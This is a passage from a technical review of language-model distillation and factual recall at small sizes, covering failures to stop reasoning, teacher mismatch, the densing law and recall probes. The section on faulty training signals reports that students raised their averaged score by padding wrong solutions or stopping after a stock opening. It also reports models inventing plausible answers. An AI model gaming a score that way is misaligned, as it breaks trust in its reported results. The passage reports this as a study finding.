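A likely reason is that reverse KL gives little weight to answers to which the student assigns low probability. Suppose the student gives the right digit a probability of 0.001 and a wrong one 0.999, while the teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The gradient that raises the right digit's score is 0.989 with forward KL and about 0.011 with reverse KL.

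### Failure to stop

Small students stop finishing their solutions in thinking mode, which keeps the ceiling on p@1 lower than it needs to be. In this mode, a model has to write a marker that ends its reasoning before it gives its final answer. In *Solving Without Stopping*, students that began with short solutions did this much less often within ten steps of distillation. The share of training solutions in which they ended their reasoning fell from 62 to 21 percent for the 4-billion-parameter student, from 45 to 13 percent for the 1.7-billion and from 58 to 11 percent for the 0.6-billion. The drop came at step 6, when the typical solution reached the limit of 7,168 tokens.

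To find the cause, the researchers examined the teacher's scores for the students' earliest solutions. Where a student had stopped, the teacher typically gave stopping a probability of 98 percent for the largest student, 76 percent for the middle one and 67 percent for the smallest. In solutions that ran to the limit, the highest probability the teacher gave to stopping at any point was typically no more than one in ten million. A student that missed the right moment to stop therefore got no signal to stop later.

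Distillation mostly kept the cases where a student stopped reasoning after a correct answer. At the start of training, these made up 52 percent of stops for the 4-billion-parameter student, 13 percent for the 1.7-billion student and 4 percent for the 0.6-billion student. Late in training, the three students ended their reasoning in 23, 6 and 2 percent of solutions, respectively. In the competition tests, which had a higher limit of 30,720 tokens, the 4-billion student still finished most of its solutions, but the smaller two often didn't.

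On problems with distinctive answers, 21 to 30 percent of the unfinished solutions contained the right number, compared with 4 to 5 percent that contained the answer to an unrelated problem. The right number typically appeared in roughly the first fifth of the text, and the student then wrote tens of thousands more characters. In some cases it may have been only an intermediate result, so its presence doesn't prove that the student had solved the problem.

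The students that began with the teacher's solutions failed in a different way. In the tests, the students with 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters never finished a solution, but they marked an average of 186 and 150 answers per attempt, respectively. The main scores count an attempt as correct if any marked answer is right. Without credit for listing several different answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's p@1 falls from 0.394 to 0.256.

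The 0.6-billion-parameter architecture is large enough to stop reasoning at sensible points. Qwen3's developers also released a fully trained model of that size, and before distillation it ended its reasoning in about 75 percent of training solutions. About 35 percent of those stops followed a correct answer, compared with 4 percent for the student that had learned from short solutions. The fully trained model had a higher token limit, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

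This model also stopped less often after 20 steps of distillation. When the researchers inserted the marker into its unfinished solutions and let it answer, it was right 36 percent of the time on problems it had usually solved before distillation, and 5 percent of the time on problems it had never solved. So failing to stop was the only thing wrong with more than a third of the unfinished solutions to the easier problems, but with very few of those to the harder ones.

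### Mismatched reasoning habits

A teacher can also fail because it reasons differently from the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) distilled the same 1.5-billion-parameter student from two teachers. One was JustRL-1.5B, a version of the student after reinforcement learning, and the other was a slightly more accurate 7-billion-parameter model. The student closed more than 80 percent of the gap to JustRL-1.5B but didn't improve at all with the larger teacher.

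The student had the capacity to improve, since it did so with JustRL-1.5B as its teacher. The difference was in how closely its predictions came to match the teacher's, which the researchers measured as the share of the 16 most probable next tokens that the two models had in common. This overlap rose from about 72 to 91 percent in successful training but stagnated with the larger teacher.

In another experiment, Li, Zuo and colleagues used JustRL-1.5B as the student and the model it had been before reinforcement learning as the teacher. The student lost almost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level when distilled from the 7-billion-parameter teacher, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. The student was evidently copying the teacher's way of reasoning, regardless of how accurate the teacher was.

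Making the student's reasoning patterns more like the teacher's can repair such failures. A 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned more from on-policy distillation with a 4-billion-parameter teacher if it first trained on 200,000 of the teacher's solutions, and throughout distillation it stayed ahead of a student that skipped this step. The first step also added much more training, so the closer match may not be the only reason for the gain. But both students were the same size, so the poor result without that step was at least partly a training failure. Even rewording the instructions to match the teacher's earlier training raised accuracy.

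Wang and colleagues found that students of the same size can learn best from different teachers. They used Qwen3 teachers with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, both trained with reinforcement learning. The base version of the 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 28.1 percent with the smaller teacher and 26.7 percent with the larger one. The fully trained version averaged 33.4 percent on four competitions with the smaller teacher and 34.4 percent with the larger one. Both differences are small. The paper attributes this to "student capacity", but the two students have the same number of parameters and differ only in their training.

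### Faulty training signals

Even a good teacher's scores can reward the wrong behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that, for much of training, the 4-billion-parameter teacher gave the base student's incorrect solutions a higher average score per token than its correct ones, so the student learned to prefer the incorrect ones.

Averaging scores over a whole solution also lets a student raise its score without solving the problem. Suppose a wrong solution has 500 tokens and a total score of −100, an average of −0.2 per token. If the student adds 1,500 tokens of filler with scores near zero, the average improves to about −0.05, although the solution is still wrong. A student can also raise the average by writing a standard opening, to which the teacher assigns high probability, and stopping before the difficult part. Wang and colleagues observed both behaviors, and in each case the average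 score rose while accuracy fell.

Limiting extreme scores reduced these problems without increasing the student's capacity. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, the base student's average rose from 26.7 to 28.1 percent. With the smaller teacher, compressing large scores instead of cutting them off raised the average from 28.1 to 30.4 percent.

The teacher's guidance also becomes less useful as a solution gets longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off long student solutions at different points and let the teacher complete them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's completions were 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the difference was 2 points. Training worked best when the limit on solution length was between 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late in the run. At 15,000, the instability began at the ends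 of solutions and spread towards the beginning.

Cui and colleagues studied a more extreme failure, in which they distilled a 4-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. After distillation, 99.4 percent of the student's solutions ran to the length limit and 38 percent were severely repetitive. Only 2.1 percent of the teacher's own solutions reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive. But the teacher gave relatively high scores to long, repetitive text when the student wrote it, probably because repetition is easy to predict. Excluding from training the solutions that reached the limit reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points, without changing the teacher or the size of the student.

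## Released models: reasoning and factual recall at small sizes

Developers have released hundreds of language models with known parameter counts, from about a hundred million to more than a trillion. These models differ in much more than size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of capacity as a controlled experiment can. But they cover a wider range of sizes and training budgets than any laboratory's experiments, and comparing older small models with newer ones shows which abilities small models have gained.

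### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure how much a model can do for its size. They fitted a curve S = f(N), where S is the test score expected of a reference model with N parameters trained on a trillion tokens. A model's density is then

ρ = f⁻¹(S) / N,

the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score, divided by the number the model actually has. A model of 4 billion parameters that scores like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

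The reference models had only 5 million to 800 million parameters, and most did no better than chance on the tests. Xiao and colleagues therefore built the curve in two steps. They used the reference models to relate size to the loss on correct answers, then used larger, well-trained models to relate that loss to test scores.

They applied this measure to 29 models that had only been pretrained. The tests were the MMLU exam, reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and two sets of programming problems. Density rose from below 0.1 for the first Llama model, released in February 2023, to about 3 for the best models of 2024. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version of the study covers 51 models up to April 2025 and estimates a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

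Xiao and colleagues attribute the growth in density largely to more and better training data. The first Llama model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Much of the growth is probably a fall in excess error, because the older models performed far below what their size allowed.

The trend has to end at some point. If the number of parameters needed for the same performance kept halving every 3.5 months, in three years a model with 5.6 million parameters would match one with 7 billion today. At 16 bits per parameter, it would hold about 90 million bits, too few to store the table of ten million random facts.

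Distillation wasn't an obvious source of the growth in density. Xiao and colleagues compared several distilled or pruned models with the larger models they came from, and only one, Gemma-2-9B, had a higher density than its original. The researchers suspect the others had too little training. The comparison doesn't show whether distillation made these models better than undistilled ones of the same size.

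### Factual recall at a fixed size

Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests models on facts that they can't work out by reasoning. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The first tier includes the capital of Norway, the fifth includes the year Eliot, Maine, was founded, and the seventh includes the body of water that the Bolshaya Khopa flows into. Li sorted the questions by giving them to six models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs in the fourth tier if Qwen3-235B answers it correctly and Qwen3-32B doesn't. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six could answer.

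After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li tested 93 open models of 135 million to 1,600 billion parameters. Their accuracy, averaged over the tiers, closely followed

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N,

where N is the number of parameters in billions (R² = 0.910). A model with ten times as many parameters therefore gets about 16 percentage points more.

Li then added release dates to the analysis, using 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026. If recall followed the densing law, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. This rules out the densing law's rate for rare facts, but not slower progress. At the upper end of the interval, a model's effective size for recall would double about every 14 months.

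Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, also found a flat trend when they independently reanalysed the first version of the data, adjusting for developer and model family. The monthly change always stayed within 0.4 points of zero. They add that the densing law was never meant to cover factual recall, so Li's result limits the law's scope but doesn't refute it.

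Li made the same calculation for scores that developers had published on other tests:

| Test | Content | Open models | R² with size alone | Change per month at fixed size, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | Mostly rare facts | 93 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.90 | +0.03 |
| MMLU | Broad multiple-choice exam | 30 | 0.71 | +0.58 |
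| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 25 | 0.69 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 0.52 | +1.99 |

Scores rose fastest on the tests that require the most reasoning. The SimpleQA figure is based on only ten models, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) found that the test contains wrong answers and covers topics unevenly. That paper offers a corrected set of 1,000 questions.

### Why small models lack rare facts

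The answers to Li's 1,400 questions contain about 14,000 bits in total, or ten bits each. The smallest model in the study has 135 million parameters and can store thousands of times as much, so its score of 12.5 percent doesn't show that these particular facts wouldn't fit. The web contains vast numbers of equally obscure facts, and a small model can't hold them all. Gu and colleagues' experiments suggest that it leaves out the ones that reduce its training loss least.

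Li's results fit this explanation, because how often a fact appears in text seems to matter more than how famous its subject is. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention the year it opened. Models correctly named well-known institutions and places in 73 percent of cases but gave the correct founding date in only 47 percent. For obscure ones, the figures were 30 and 26 percent.

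*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for scholarly references. Recall followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against a combination of model size and how common the topic was in the training data. The curve explained about 60 percent of the variation across 16 models. Larger models mainly gained knowledge of less-cited work rather than improving evenly across topics.

### Total and active parameters

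Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's study, total parameter count explained 67 percent of the variation in recall, and the number of parameters active per token explained 41 percent.

In a mixture-of-experts model, total parameter count predicts factual recall better than active parameter count does, because training can store a fact in any of the experts. When a question mentions the relevant subject, the model can send the tokens that name it to the experts that hold the fact. The other experts are idle for that question but hold facts for other questions. The number of active parameters mainly determines how much computation each token gets.

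In the Qwen3.5 family, scores rose with total parameter count, even when fewer parameters were active. A model with 27 billion parameters, all active, scored 51.8 percent. A mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters scored 54.8 percent with only 3 billion active, and one with 397 billion scored 64.7 percent with 17 billion active. Allen-Zhu and Li had found the same dependence on total size in controlled experiments with invented biographies.

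### What comparisons of released models cannot separate

A recall score gives only a rough estimate of a model's size. An accuracy of 60 percent corresponds to about 180 billion parameters, but the 90 percent prediction interval runs from 56 billion to 570 billion. Estimates for the largest closed models are even less certain. The first version of the study estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence got 1.5 trillion after removing ambiguous questions and correcting how the scores treated wrong answers. Li's current estimate is 4.7 trillion. In reply to Benjamin and Lawrence, Li said that AI agents had produced the first version in about four days, and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

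Refusals can also make a model appear to know less than it does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1. On the fifth tier, the older model declined to answer 15 percent of the questions and the newer one 85 percent. A change in when the model declines to answer is a much more likely explanation for the drop than a difference in size, which would require the newer model to have less than a twentieth of the older one's parameters.

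A model may also fail to retrieve a fact that it has stored. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 60.1 percent when it answered directly and 77.3 percent when it reasoned first, with the same number of parameters. That was the largest gain among 30 models tested both ways. The average gain was 2.3 points, and reasoning did not help on the most obscure questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that recall is "the bottleneck for parametric factuality", meaning the accuracy of a model's answers when it relies on its parameters alone.

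Training matters too. Cohere's Command R+ has 104 billion parameters and scored 46.6 percent, while the same company's Command A has 111 billion and scored 61.2 percent. The small difference in size can't explain a gap of nearly 15 points. The models may have differed in training data, amount of training or how often they refused to answer, and the scores don't show which of these mattered.

Larger models usually train on more text, so part of the relation between size and recall may come from the extra text. Developers also choose which models to release and may have trained them on material that resembles the tests. Controlled experiments that train models of different sizes on the same facts, equally often, are therefore better evidence that size itself limits how many facts a model can store.

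### Distilled models on mathematics and recall

Reasoning and factual recall can change differently with size in released students. The table combines Li's recall scores with the developers' own mathematics results on AIME 2024, taken from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and the Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). All figures are percentages.

| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2024 | Factual recall |
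|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 70.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70 billion | 70.0 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, teacher | 235 billion | 85.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 79.3 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 76.0 | 42.2 |

DeepSeek's two students are about equally good at mathematics, but the larger one has much better recall. Li used Qwen3-235B to sort the questions, which distorts that model's recall score, so the DeepSeek comparison is more reliable.

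The 70-billion-parameter student can also be compared with the model it started from, Llama 3.3, which has the same architecture. Llama 3.3 scored 56.8 percent on recall and the student scored 57.2, so distillation closed only 0.4 points of the 13.5-point gap between Llama 3.3 and the teacher. DeepSeek trained the student mainly on solutions to reasoning problems, which probably mentioned few of the facts in Li's test, so the small gain doesn't prove that the student had no room for more facts. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) also reports that distillation helps reasoning more than factual recall when it is done between pretraining and the final stages of training.

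A small model's poor mathematics score may be a poor measure of its capacity. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent on AIME 2024. VibeThinker-1.5B, which has the same architecture, scored 80.3 percent, according to *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025). Limited capacity therefore doesn't explain at least 51 points of the DeepSeek student's shortfall, unless VibeThinker had seen the problems, which were public before its training.

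*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) describes a larger successor with 3 billion parameters. It reports results on recent mathematics competitions and programming problems comparable to those of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading models of late 2025. The paper proposes that reasoning with checkable answers can be compressed into a small set of parameters, while broad knowledge needs many.

The evidence for the second half of this hypothesis is mixed. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* cites a gap of 20 to 40 points between VibeThinker-1.5B and leading models on GPQA, and suggests that small models may be inherently limited in general knowledge. But GPQA scores at a fixed size have risen by about 2 points a month, and at that rate the gap is 10 to 20 months of progress. The flat trend for rare facts is stronger evidence of a limit.

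Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Google's 27-billion-parameter model improved much more at mathematical reasoning than at factual recall. Its score on the MATH problems rose from 55.6 to 89.0 percent, according to Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Its recall score in Li's test rose only from 42.8 to 46.5 percent, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 47.0 percent on the same test.

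### Answers that a student has no room to store

Training a student on facts it can't store may teach it to invent answers. Suppose a teacher gives the founding year of each museum in a large set, but the student can store only the pattern that the years are spread evenly from 1900 to 1999. The student minimises its loss by giving each year a probability of 1 percent, for a loss of ln 100, or 4.61 nats. When someone asks about a particular museum, it writes a plausible year and is wrong 99 percent of the time.

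The student could instead put half of its probability on "I don't know". But the teacher never writes that, so the student's loss would rise to ln 200, or 5.30 nats. A confident guess therefore gives a lower training loss than admitting ignorance. In Li's tests, models gave wrong answers to 37 to 47 percent of questions about founding years, where any four-digit number in the right range looks reasonable, but to fewer than 1 percent of questions about capitals.

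In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested what happens when fine-tuning, a short additional round of training, includes unfamiliar facts. They mixed questions that a model could already answer with questions it couldn't. The model learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes on facts it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm.

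In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues varied the answers attached to unfamiliar training questions. The model's later answers to other unfamiliar questions resembled those training answers. When the researchers replaced the training answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model learned to say this when it lacked the knowledge.

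Neither study shows that the model had run out of capacity. The harm can arise whenever the training answers go beyond what the model has learned, which is likely when a small student is trained on a large teacher's answers. DeepSeek-R1 answered 70.3 percent of Li's questions correctly and its 32-billion-parameter student 43.5 percent, so on at least 26.8 percent of all the questions, the teacher answered correctly and the student either answered wrongly or declined.

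A developer can test the student first and use "I don't know" as the training answer wherever the student fails. Copying the teacher's refusals wouldn't solve the problem, because the teacher declines only when it doesn't know the answer itself. Learning when to say "I don't know" still takes some capacity, because telling known facts from unknown ones requires memory, as Guo and Li proved.

Small models can learn to decline to answer, though. On the three hardest tiers, when GPT-4.1 and its mini version didn't give a right answer, they gave a wrong one instead of declining 98 to 99 percent of the time. The small versions of GPT-5 did so 3 to 4 percent of the time. The rate of invented answers therefore depends heavily on training as well as on how much a model knows.

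### Facts outside the parameters

A model doesn't need to store a fact if it can look it up. The answers in the table of ten million random facts would fit in a file of about 12.5 megabytes. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt.

A search tool can greatly improve a small model's score on factual questions. *Jan-nano Technical Report* (Dao and Vu, 2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 83.2 percent on SimpleQA with a search tool. Google reports that the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 4.0 percent from its parameters alone. The two models were also trained differently, but that probably explains little of the gap.

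A model that retrieves text still has to interpret it. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) tested this by having Qwen2.5 models of several sizes identify medical conditions. The 32-billion-parameter model gained mostly from the retrieved text itself. The 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models also gained a great deal from training on the reasoning of a 671-billion-parameter teacher, which taught them to interpret the text. With both retrieval and this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model performed about as well as a 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning training.

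Retrieval gave the smallest models facts they hadn't stored. Distillation helped the same architecture make better use of the retrieved text, which means its earlier difficulty was a training failure. Retrieval doesn't add layers, so a model too shallow to combine several facts in one pass still has to write out intermediate steps.

A model can also keep facts in a separate store of parameters. In *Pretraining with Hierarchical Memories* (2025), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues trained a model of 160 million parameters that fetches another 18 million for each input from a bank of 4.6 billion. It performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. Most of the parameters can stay in slower, cheaper memory until an input needs them. The complete system doesn't store facts more compactly, though, because it has far more parameters than the model it matched.
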